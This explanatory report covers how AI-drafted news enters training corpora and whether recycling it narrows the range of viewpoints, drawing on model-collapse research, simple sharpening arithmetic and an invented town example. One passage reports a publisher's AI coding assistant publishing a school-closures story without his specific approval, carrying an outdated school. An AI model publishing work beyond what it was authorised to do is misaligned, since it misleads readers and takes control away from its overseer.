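# News written with AI as training data, and its effect on the range of viewpoints

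## How a news story drafted with a model becomes training data

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word of a text and can then write text of their own. News organisations now use them to produce part of what they publish. The companies that build the models collect much of their training text from the web, including news sites. An article that one model helped to write can therefore end up in a later model's training text.

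Model-drafted news is any published news or opinion article whose text a language model wholly or partly produced, whether or not a person edited it. The worry is that newsrooms will publish the same few points of view from models, and that models will then learn them again from the published articles. An article can be accurate and pleasant to read and still tell the same side of the story as every other article on the subject.

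A news story drafted with a model becomes training data when it enters a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which developers first train a model, before they tune it to follow instructions. Many of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before a story reaches the corpus, several steps can drop it, copy it or remove the record of how it was made.

### What newsrooms use models for

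When a newsroom uses a model to check spelling, very few of the model's choices reach print, because the reporter has already chosen the facts, their order and whom to quote. A model that translates a story chooses the wording but keeps the reporter's claims in the same order. A model that summarizes a story also chooses what to leave out, and one that writes a full draft also chooses the opening, the order and the quotations.

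Large outlets sit at different points on this scale. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares several of them using their public documents. The BBC uses models to translate, to turn long articles into bullet points and to rewrite regional stories in its house style, and a journalist approves each result. Reuters runs corporate press releases through a tool called Fact Genie. Such tools let it send some financial alerts within six to eight seconds, but journalists must still verify the output.

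The form of a news story is hard to separate from its meaning, but journalists tend to think they can hand over the form and keep control of the meaning. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) heard this view repeatedly when they interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. A producer at a German public broadcaster pointed out how a small change in wording can affect meaning: "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" hints that something had kept the shops shut.

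The same researchers had models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader. The new versions generally kept the main idea, but only about 75% of the points that a researcher and a journalist had marked as essential. Explicitly telling the models to preserve meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that even asking a model to shorten an article leaves it some editorial judgement.

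A reporter may also ask a chatbot for background and then write the story without it. The model has influenced which sources the reporter found, but the story is not model-drafted news.

### From the reporter's notes to the website

In an invented town, Aldermere, the council votes 5–2 to replace 40 parking spaces on Mill Street with a bus lane. The local reporter notes the vote and a planner's estimate that bus journeys will be six minutes shorter. The notes also mention a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers and a nurse who takes the bus to her early shift. In one line near the bottom, the reporter has written that a councillor objected to the traffic survey because it took place during the school holidays.

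The reporter pastes the notes into a model and asks for 400 words. The draft opens with the vote and the planner's estimate. It gives the shopkeeper one sentence towards the end and leaves out the objection to the survey. Everything in it is true. The editor corrects a misspelt name, trims a paragraph and approves the story. She hasn't seen the notes, so she doesn't know that the objection was left out.

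The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026) describes a careful routine at a Tucson news site. The publisher, Nicholas De Leon, built software that transcribes streamed meetings and drafts reports from the transcripts. He reads each draft against the transcript before approving it. The site's report on a city council meeting names both the model that drafted it and the person who edited it.

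Other publishers record less. Daily News, a company that supplies AI-written articles to local sites, credits stories to a "business desk" or a "profiles desk" rather than to a person, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*. Some of its editions have no local editor. The law doesn't always require a label either. Yu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts AI-generated text on matters of public interest from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. If Aldermere's editor worked in the EU, she would not have to disclose the model's use.

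A story's text can also change after publication. De Leon's coding assistant once published a feature on proposed school closures without his specific approval, and it included a school that the district had already taken off the list. He put a corrected story at the same web address, with no note about the earlier one. An archive that copied the page before the correction would hold the faulty version, with nothing to warn later readers.

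### Sister papers and rewrites

The Aldermere paper belongs to a chain, and three sister papers reprint the story. Some chains now publish machine-made versions as well as reprints. McClatchy, an American company with 30 newspapers, introduced a "Content Scaling Agent" in 2026 that mostly summarises articles by its own staff (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). Reporters in unionised newsrooms refused to have their names on the results, and many of the papers then used editors' names instead, along with a notice about AI.

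Outlets that didn't report a story can also publish new versions of it. Howard (2026) found in *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* that Prism News uses AI to rewrite other outlets' local reporting in northern Michigan.

The Aldermere story might now exist as six pages: the original, three reprints, a summary and a rival site's rewrite. The summary leaves out the shopkeeper. None of the six mentions the disputed survey, so a model that works only from the published text cannot restore it.

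### From the website to the corpus

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves copies. It may never reach a small paper's site, and some publishers block it. On other sites, it may come back every few months and save the same article again.

Developers of commercial models seldom describe what they do with such copies, but some open projects document it in detail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a process that starts with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. The first step is to separate the text of the article from the menus, adverts and code around it.

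The choice of extraction program strongly affects which pages end up in a corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extraction programs on the same pages and then applied the same later filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% did so under only one of the three programs. The Aldermere story could therefore drop out of a corpus for reasons unrelated to its content.

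The label "drafted with AI" is also most at risk during extraction, because it often sits in a box or footer, which extractors are designed to remove. The publication date can be lost too. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a newer method of building corpora, compares itself with four well-known web corpora and finds that none of them extracts page metadata, meaning structured details such as the publication date. It adds that Resiliparse, the extractor used for Olmo 3, does not recover these details reliably.

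An article's web address often stays with its text in a training corpus. A developer can then tell which site the article came from, even when nothing in the record shows how the site produced it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified state media articles in FineWeb, a large public corpus, by matching the outlets' web addresses.

The pages then go through rough filters. Olmo 3's filters remove spam, pages that are too short or too long, pages with too many symbols, and anything not in English. They remove about 85% of the documents. The Aldermere summary might be too short to pass, and a Spanish translation of the story would fail.

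Then the developers remove duplicates, in three passes:

- They delete exact copies, which cuts Olmo 3's pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
- They look for near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and keep only the most recently crawled one from each group. That leaves 9.8 billion.
- They cut long passages that recur across the remaining documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each.

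Removing duplicates will probably leave only one page out of the Aldermere original and its three reprints. The remaining page may be a sister paper's copy that never carried the AI label. The rival's rewrite stays in because its sentences are different. This process removes repeated wording but does little about a repeated point of view, and a language model makes it very easy to say the same thing in new words.

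FineWeb is less strict about duplicates than Olmo 3's corpus. It removes them only within each crawl, so an article saved in several crawls can appear several times. Li, Haider and colleagues counted 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora and estimated that removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million.

The last steps determine how much each surviving page counts. In Olmo 3, a small classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble examples of good text, which include several collections of chatbot conversations. Olmo 3 follows the approach of an earlier filter, which also selects for text resembling a set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, according to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). It seems plausible that such a filter would score a model's tidy draft higher than a reporter's rougher copy, though only a direct comparison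 on news could confirm it.

The scores then affect how often the model sees a page. Olmo 3 sorts pages into 24 topics, with 20 levels of quality in each, and weights each group separately. In one example, it discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. It chooses the balance of topics by testing which mixtures help small models on benchmarks. These tests strongly favour science, mathematics and software, so a report on a bus lane does little to improve the results.

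Other corpora give news more weight. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Japanese model, lists a sampling weight of 8 for one news source, compared with 4 for its large Japanese web corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, repeats its news six times in the training mixture. The same article could therefore be missing from one model's training data and repeated many times in another's.

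### Licensed archives

AI companies also get news without a crawler when a publisher licenses its archive and supplies it directly. In May 2025, for example, The New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon for uses that include training Amazon's own models.

A publisher's archive can hold details that a crawl would lose. *Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes an in-house project at the Swedish publisher Bonnier News, not a licence to an outside company. The team took 21.7 million of Bonnier's articles, published from 1991 to 2026, and used them to train existing models further on Swedish journalism. They could filter by the publisher's own tags and article types, but they still had to deal with syndication, because Bonnier's titles often run each other's stories. They grouped near-copies and kept the longest in each group, and the whole clean-up left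 14.6 million articles.

If the Aldermere story had been supplied this way, it would probably have kept its date and byline. The archive could also include its provenance, a record of where a text came from and what tools made or changed it, but only if someone in the newsroom wrote down that a model produced the draft.

### What it means for news to become less varied

Suppose that two papers cover the vote. One writes:

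> Councillors voted 5–2 on Tuesday to replace 40 parking spaces on Mill Street with a bus lane, which planners say will make journeys six minutes faster.

The other writes:

> Planners expect bus trips through Aldermere to soon take six minutes less, now that the council has agreed to replace 40 parking bays on Mill Street with a bus lane.

These sentences share few phrases, but they rest on the same source and present the decision as a matter of faster buses. Now compare the first of them with a version from a third paper:

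> Councillors voted 5–2 on Tuesday to replace 40 parking spaces on Mill Street with a bus lane, which shopkeepers say will drive their customers away.

The first eighteen words are identical. The viewpoint is not.

Researchers measure several kinds of diversity, and this example shows how they differ. Lexical diversity is variety in words and phrasing across a set of texts, and it is high in the two sentences about faster buses. Semantic diversity is how far texts differ in meaning. Researchers usually measure it with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A common score is the average of 1 − cos(*a*, *b*) over all pairs of texts, where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the two texts and the cosine is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. All three sentences concern one vote on one street, so their score might be low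 even though the planners and shopkeepers disagree.

Viewpoint diversity is the variety of positions, frames and sources in a set of texts on an issue. A frame is the angle from which a text presents its facts, such as faster buses or lost trade. Measuring viewpoint diversity is harder than counting words because someone has to decide which positions and frames count as different.

Media scholars also distinguish between who produces news, what they produce and what audiences encounter, a division that Yu and colleagues take from Napoli. What audiences encounter matters less for training data, because a crawler can save an article that nobody read.

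Quality decay is a separate problem, a fall in fluency, accuracy or predictive performance (how well a model predicts text it has not seen). Research on model collapse covers both kinds of loss, since models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare content and then quality. A newsroom is much better placed to notice the decay in quality than the loss of rare content. One professional whom Yu and colleagues interviewed described making ten short versions of a master article and checking them for factual accuracy. All three Aldermere sentences would pass that check, and so would ten versions that quoted only the planners.

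Suppose ten newspapers cover the vote, and six lead with the planners and four with the shopkeepers. A few years later, on a similar vote, nine lead with the planners and one with the shopkeepers. Every article is still accurate, and the prose may have improved. Can the range of viewpoints in the news, and in models trained on it, shrink in this way?

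## The case that recycled news narrows viewpoints before it lowers quality

The main argument that recycled news can narrow viewpoints before it lowers quality comes from research on model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of collapse that occur when each new model trains on text from the one before. In early model collapse, a model starts to lose the tails of the original distribution, the content that appeared only rarely. In late model collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original text and often varies far less. After they had retrained a small model this way nine times, it responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

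An editor would notice a model's nonsensical text about jackrabbits much sooner than the loss of a rare view. Shumailov and colleagues worry about that loss partly because of fairness, since rare events are "often relevant to marginalized groups".

Their experiment doesn't isolate the early stage, because the model's predictions got worse while its output narrowed. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that later analyses argue the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. The claim that viewpoints narrow before quality falls therefore rests largely on mathematics. A view can disappear from the training text by chance, or fade because models produce competing views more often.

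### Losing a view by chance

Suppose a share *p* = 2% of all articles about new bus lanes mention a dispute over a traffic survey. If a developer collects *n* of these articles at random, the chance that none of them mentions such a dispute is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 36% for 50 articles (0.98⁵⁰) and under 2% for 200.

A model trained only on articles that omit the dispute has no example of it to reproduce. The next model, trained on the first model's articles, has no example either. Once a view has disappeared from the training data, only text from outside this cycle can bring it back.

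The *n* in this formula is the number of articles on the subject. A corpus of billions of documents may hold only a handful about bus lanes in towns like Aldermere. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, make a similar point about sequences of words. When a model has more contexts to learn, it has fewer examples of each, and its output for any one context is likely to collapse sooner.

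They also prove that when each model trains only on *n* samples from the previous one, expected variety is multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*) each generation. Variety here is the chance that two randomly chosen articles use different frames. If 80% of articles lead with the planners and 20% with the shopkeepers, it is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. With 50 samples per generation, it would fall to about 0.26 after ten generations. With 1,000 samples, it would fall only to 0.317.

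The shopkeepers' frame might rise by chance from 20% to 24% in one generation and drop to 17% in the next, but its expected share stays at 20% throughout, so chance doesn't steadily favour the majority. Eventually, though, one frame takes over completely, and the other cannot return. Seddik and colleagues prove that each option's chance of surviving equals its starting share, so the shopkeepers' frame would survive one time in five.

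Training only on model output is a worst case that Seddik and colleagues consider unlikely in practice, and enough human text in the training data can prevent the collapse. Even in that worst case, chance alone removes viewpoints slowly when a subject has plenty of coverage.

### Giving the common view more than its share

A model can also use the most common frame more often than its training text did, an effect known as sharpening. For two frames, a simple formula is:

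*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

Here *p* is the minority frame's share of the training articles and *p*′ is its share of the articles the model writes. The model reproduces the shares exactly when *a* is 1 and exaggerates the majority frame's share when *a* is greater than 1.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, because each generation simply raises the odds to the power *a*. Suppose that shopkeepers lead 20% of the stories, so the odds against their frame are 4 to 1, and that *a* is 1.5. The first model turns 4 to 1 into 8 to 1, which leaves the shopkeepers with 11% of stories. The second model trains on those stories and makes the odds about 23 to 1. After the third they are about 108 to 1. A weaker tendency, with *a* at 1.1, works in the same direction but takes much longer:

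| Who wrote the stories | Shopkeepers' share if *a* = 1.1 | Shopkeepers' share if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reporters | 20% | 20% |
| First model | 18% | 11% |
| Second model | 16% | 4% |
| Third model | 14% | 1% |

Both values of *a* are assumptions rather than measurements, and the example adds no fresh human text at any stage. It shows how the process would work but not how fast it happens in real news.

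Every story in the table could be fluent and true, and the shift in framing would hardly change perplexity, the usual measure of predictive performance. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between at each point. Suppose the third model still writes each frame as well as ever, but leads with shopkeepers in 0.92% of stories instead of the original 20%. On the original mix of stories, this error lowers the log-probability that the model assigns to a story by an average of 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.0092) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9908) ≈ 0.44. Spread over 400 words, that raises perplexity by about 0.1%.

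Research on distillation, in which one model trains on another's output, also suggests that a model can become narrower without getting worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated self-distillation improved a model, and other work in which it made the model's function progressively narrower.

### Why a model might sharpen

The formula comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) give the formula for any number of options in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them all to add up to 1. An *a* of 1.5 therefore matches a temperature of about 0.67. In practice, temperature acts on one word or part of a word at a time, so that temperature wouldn't sharpen a choice of frame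 by exactly the amount in the table.

Marchi and colleagues then study a model that keeps all its old training data and adds its own output in each round. At any sampling temperature below 1, the model almost always ends up producing only a few of its possible outputs, unless enough outside data arrive in each round. At a temperature of exactly 1, its output can drift but has no built-in tendency towards the most common outputs. The researchers think it especially unlikely that all the models adding text to the public web would sample at exactly 1.

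Post-training can also favour common answers, and newsrooms generally draft with post-trained models. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, which researchers call typicality bias, and models tuned on their ratings produce more of them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu that traces the loss of variety to this tuning. On 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark, the tuned models' repeated answers all meant essentially the same thing. That may be good when a question has one right answer, but a news story can open in several equally truthful ways.

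*Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that tuned models are even worse than their untuned versions at producing random numbers. It lists typicality bias and sharpening among the proposed causes of lost variety.

Sharpening also makes it easier to lose a view by chance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat repeated training as a random walk. The number of samples sets the length of each step, and bias in learning from them gives the walk a direction. They show that substantial bias speeds up the collapse, so the number of samples has to grow faster from one generation to the next to prevent it. In the Aldermere example, a sample of 50 articles has about one chance in 70,000 of missing a frame that appears in 20% of them. Once sharpening has cut the frame to 1%, that chance is about 60%.

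### From narrower models to narrower knowledge

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024, published in *AI and Society* in 2025) extends the argument from models to people. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to humans and of what they think is available and worth having. The reporter's notebook in Aldermere may still contain the objection to the traffic survey, but the objection won't affect public debate if nobody thinks there is anything to look for.

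Peterson explores this with a simulation in which 25 people repeatedly choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole range of knowledge, pay less for an AI-assisted sample from the middle of the range, or do neither. The range is a bell-shaped curve, and AI-assisted samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples. People can see how useful earlier samples were, so they have a reason to return to full-range samples when rare knowledge becomes valuable.

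In the default version, this incentive isn't strong enough. When the AI option costs the same as the other, public knowledge ends up 0.09 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. A 20% discount on the AI option increases the distance to 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth, and a 50% discount increases it to 0.40.

These figures depend heavily on the simulation's settings, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. If the AI option covers everything within two standard deviations, it does very little harm. People also do better when they learn quickly what the AI option leaves out. The narrowing keeps getting worse only when the simulation includes new generations, who assume that the knowledge they inherit is the full range. Without them, the public loses the edges of the curve, but the narrowing then stops.

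A "generation" here can be a human generation or a round of AI processing. Peterson's use of the term also covers the case where a reader sees an AI summary of an AI-written article that draws on pages edited with AI. The summary and the rewrite of the Aldermere story start a similar chain.

Viewpoints can narrow without anyone publishing a falsehood. Peterson imagines asking a model "What causes inflation?" and getting the answer "monetary policy". Many economists would accept that answer, but a reader would not learn from it that other schools of thought exist.

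In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, economists use "knowledge collapse" in a different sense, to mean the loss of shared general knowledge when AI advice leads people to put less effort into learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this result depends on how much less effort people make, which the economists didn't measure.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) extend the argument to the way people write and reason. In their opinion paper, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, they argue that training favours frequent patterns while "smoothing over minority representations". They add that people who use the models then pick up those patterns, and their writing helps to train the next models, so "homogenization becomes cyclical", as they put it in an earlier version of the paper (Sourati,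 Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025).

They add that the models converge on the centre of the training text, which isn't neutral and lies closer to the views of wealthier, English-speaking populations. In local news, the most common view in the training text may not be the most common view in the town. Even if most people in Aldermere agreed with the shopkeepers, every model-drafted story could still lead with faster buses.

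A model that predicted the next word perfectly and sampled at a temperature of 1 would reproduce rare views at their original rate. The extra weight on common views must come from something else, such as a lower temperature, post-training or imperfect learning. The earlier version therefore goes too far in attributing part of the problem to next-word prediction itself, on the grounds that it favours likely continuations.

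Sourati and colleagues also accept that some standardisation is useful because it helps people understand one another. Their later study of more than 880,000 texts found that language models were making writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This supports their claims about style more than their claims about perspective.

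### Why news might count for more than its volume

News could be a small part of a corpus and still have a large influence, because a news report is often the first text about an event. Other writers take their facts from it, and often their framing too. Someone writing a history of Aldermere's buses may well start from the local paper's report or one of its rewrites. A model trained later could then learn about the vote from many texts that are all based on one draft.

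This argument does not rest on a measured effect. To test it, researchers would need to follow many events from the first report to what later models write about them. They could then compare events first reported in a model-drafted story with events first reported by a human writing without a model.

The argument looks strongest for small events. A national election produces thousands of accounts by people who were there, so no single article can determine how later models describe it. A council vote may leave only one news report and the official minutes. If a crawler finds the minutes, they might include an objection the report left out, but minutes seldom explain what a decision means for a shopkeeper or a nurse.

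The supply of first reports could also shrink. Peterson warns about AI's effect on the income of journalists, who produce information rather than just pass it on. If a town goes from three reporters to one, the *n* in the sampling formula shrinks before any developer collects pages for training.

News also influences which subjects people consider important, which media scholars call agenda-setting. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) applies this idea to language models. If a few models become the main way people get information, the companies behind them gain much of the power to decide which subjects receive attention. Again, this is a reason to expect a large effect but does not measure one.

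Counting model-drafted articles would also miss stories that people write themselves after consulting a chatbot. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about those it lists, which an AI detector would not flag. The paper also acknowledges that writers who all read Google's top results can converge in much the same way without AI, although AI makes it far cheaper to publish large numbers of similar articles.

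### Whether using many models would prevent it

One objection is that newsrooms don't all use the same model, so the models' different tendencies might balance out. For example, the Aldermere paper might draft with Claude and its rival with ChatGPT.

The models would balance each other out only if they leaned in different directions. Suppose half of all stories come from a model that cuts the shopkeepers' frame from 20% to 11%. To keep the overall share at 20%, the frame would have to appear in about 29% of the other half. A second model that sharpens less, with *a* at 1.1, would use it in only 18%, so the overall share would still fall to between 14% and 15%.

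*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) finds a similar condition for writing style. In its mathematical model, each writer gradually moves towards a target that mixes the writer's preferred style with the style of an AI tool. Differences between writers shrink towards zero if everyone has the same target, but some variety survives indefinitely if the targets differ, even when everybody uses the same tool.

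Another of their results counts against the idea that the training loop causes the narrowing. When all writers conform to a shared tool to the same degree, retraining the tool on their work changes the style they converge on but leaves them just as far apart as before, so the narrowing comes from the shared tool itself. However, the retrained tool in this model only averages the writers' styles. It doesn't lose anything through sampling or give common styles extra weight, and the case for narrowing relies on those two processes.

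The objection can be answered only if different companies' models lean the same way. One reason to expect this is that many developers start from Common Crawl, and sharpening favours whichever frame is most common in the text they share. Models can also learn from one another's published output, although *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have looked at the long-term effects. Different models do tend to converge on open-ended questions, according to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. But if one company's model usually led with the shopkeepers and another's with the planners, newsrooms that used both could keep both frames in print, however strongly each model favoured its own.

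## The case that the effect is small or has other causes

In the example, the shopkeepers' frame fell from 20% of stories to 1% in three generations because each model trained only on stories by the model before it. Developers usually keep old text and add new text to it, so human writing may limit this kind of decline. Viewpoints may instead be narrowing for reasons unrelated to training on model output, such as newspapers' habit of copying press releases.

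### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, each generation became worse at predicting the original stories. When they instead added the new stories to the old ones, later models predicted the originals at least as well as the first model did.

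GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" text in this experiment came from a model. The experiment therefore tests the value of keeping the earliest text, regardless of its source.

The same researchers explain the difference with a much simpler kind of model, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Its error after training on the original data is *E* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the amount of noise, *d* is the number of input variables and *T* is the number of data points in each batch. After *n* rounds of training, the error is:

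- *E* × *n* if each batch replaces the last
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if the batches accumulate

Each new batch of data adds noise. If a model trains only on the latest batch, it keeps all of the previous model's error and adds the same amount of squared error, *E*, every round. If the old batches stay, batch number *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data and moves the model only 1/*i* as far, so it adds only 1/*i*² times *E*. After ten rounds, the error is ten times *E* with replacement but only 1.55 times *E* with accumulation, and with accumulation it can never exceed about 1.64 times *E*.

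More data alone would not be enough. When the researchers enlarged the training set but filled it entirely with the latest model's output, the error still rose without limit, though more slowly.

Training on all the accumulated data may be too expensive for developers. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested models that train on a fixed-size sample of it. In five settings, including language models, the error rose faster than when models trained on all the data, but more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

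They also find that if each round adds *n* samples from a bell curve fitted to all the earlier data, the expected variance settles at its original value multiplied by sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*), rather than shrinking to zero. The same factor applies to a choice between two frames. With 50 articles per generation, the variety score in the Aldermere example would fall from 0.32 to 0.31 and stay there, whereas it would eventually fall to zero if each generation's articles replaced the earlier data.

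Keeping old text therefore protects rare views well against chance, but much less against sharpening. Suppose people write the first batch of stories, models write nine more batches of the same size, and the sharpening exponent *a* is 1.5. The shopkeepers' frame would still fall to 6% of the accumulated stories, and more batches would reduce it further. Marchi and colleagues conclude that when models sharpen, someone has to preserve the original data and deliberately put it back into training.

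### Adding new human text

Reporters also keep writing new stories. Suppose that models write a share *s* of each generation's training text and that people write the rest, still leading with the shopkeepers 20% of the time. The frame's share in the next generation is then:

*p*′ = (1 − *s*) × 0.20 + *s* × *f*(*p*)

Here *p* is the frame's current share of the training text and *f* is the sharpening formula. With *a* at 1.5 and *s* at 0.09, the first step gives 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.11 ≈ 0.192. Later steps barely change it, and the frame settles at about 19%:

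| Share of training text written by models | Shopkeepers' share of training text | Shopkeepers' share of the model's own stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 11% |
| 9% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 13% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.4% |

If models write 9% of the training text, recycling makes little difference. The model leads with the shopkeepers in only 10% of its stories, but that would rise only to 11% if it had been trained on no model-written text. Nearly all the narrowing happens in the single step from training text to output. If models write 50% of the text, recycling matters more, though weak sharpening would still do little. With *a* at 1.1, the shopkeeper frame would settle at about 18% of the training text.

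*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a more general result. In each round, people add *m* new examples and a model adds *k*. If training never shifts a given bias by more than δ in one round, the total shift can't exceed δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. That limit is 1.1δ when models supply 9% of the new examples, 2δ at 50% and 10δ at 90%. The bias can be anything measurable, such as a gender skew in image labels, so in principle it could be a preference for one way of framing news stories.

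Taori and Hashimoto also found that toxicity and repetition in language models' output grew much less when the models sampled from their probabilities than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

### What the reassuring results measure

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the case for a small effect, because it finds that a model can collapse even if only 1% of its training data is synthetic. Collapse here means that adding more data no longer improves the model, because the synthetic share leaves a lasting error. In the paper's simplest setting, with plenty of data, that error is roughly *s*² times a measure of how far the synthetic data differ from the real data, where *s* is the synthetic share. At 1%, *s*² is one ten-thousandth, and at 50% it is a quarter. So a small synthetic share can limit a model's improvement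 without making each generation worse than the last.

The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. Some concern prediction error, such as error that grows without limit, and others concern the distribution of the output, such as the loss of rare content. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then stopped rising, but only one called it collapse.

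Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic experiments, especially those that delete all earlier data. They expect that prediction error won't grow without limit as synthetic text accumulates alongside human text. But they also expect some rare content to disappear, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly. The narrowing of viewpoints is closer to the loss of rare content than to growing error, so a limit on error wouldn't rule it out.

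In one experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, keeping all the earlier images as each model added new ones. The error rose far more slowly than when new images replaced the earlier ones, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender. But the models no longer seemed to produce finer details such as glasses and accessories. In a news story, a shopkeeper's objection could be a similar detail.

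Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long it would take chance alone to leave a model with only one possible output. The expected number of model generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. For all public text, that comes to trillions of generations. For 50 articles and two frames split 80 to 20, it would be only a few dozen. Even a few dozen generations could take decades, so if a view disappears from models within a few years, sharpening is a more likely cause than chance.

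### Whether people keep writing as before

The mixture calculation assumes that human reporters continue to lead with the shopkeepers 20% of the time. Taori and Hashimoto similarly assume that new human examples always follow the original distribution. But reporters who read model-drafted stories, or draft with models themselves, may start to choose the same frames as the models.

*The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 language models, and *Technohybridism* (2026) note that such a loop can run through people, even if no model trains directly on another's output.

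If human reporters copy the mix of frames in the previous generation's stories, the formula becomes *p*′ = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *f*(*p*), and nothing pulls the shopkeepers' share back towards 20%. Even with *s* at 0.09, that share would fall to about 12% after ten generations and keep falling, instead of settling at 19%.

This is an extreme assumption. A reporter who goes to the council meeting can hear the shopkeepers directly, whatever other papers have written. Reporters are most likely to copy the existing frame when they cover the vote from a desk, using a press release and other outlets' stories. Many worked this way long before language models.

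### Copying before language models

*A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) traced the sources of 2,207 articles in British national newspapers and found that 60% came wholly or mainly from news agency copy or public relations material. Public relations material alone accounted for 19%. The combined figure for radio and television news was 34%.

In Aldermere, the council's press office could have narrowed the coverage in the same way without an AI model. It would have sent out a release about faster buses, a news agency would have shortened it, and nine out of ten papers would have led with the planners' view. The shopkeepers have no press office, so their view would have appeared only in the paper that sent someone to Mill Street.

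Copying on this scale makes news from before language models a poor baseline for variety. If nine of ten papers already led with the planners in 2006, the same result today is no evidence that models narrowed the coverage. But copying could by itself explain a new fall in variety only if newsrooms now copy more than before, perhaps because they have lost reporters.

Copied agency stories may also affect training corpora less than they affect readers, because developers remove many near-copies but tend to keep reworded versions. Copying can therefore explain narrow coverage in newspapers better than the weight of that coverage in a corpus.

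### News outlets that block AI crawlers

Publishers can also change the range of news in a corpus by withdrawing from it. Many do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a site. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file in tests in 2025.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files in September 2025 from the one million websites that Chrome users visited most. They used Common Crawl's archive to trace changes since 2023. They also collected the files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and factual reliability.

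About a third of the news outlets (34.2%) blocked GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The rates differed widely between types of outlet:

| Rating of the news outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

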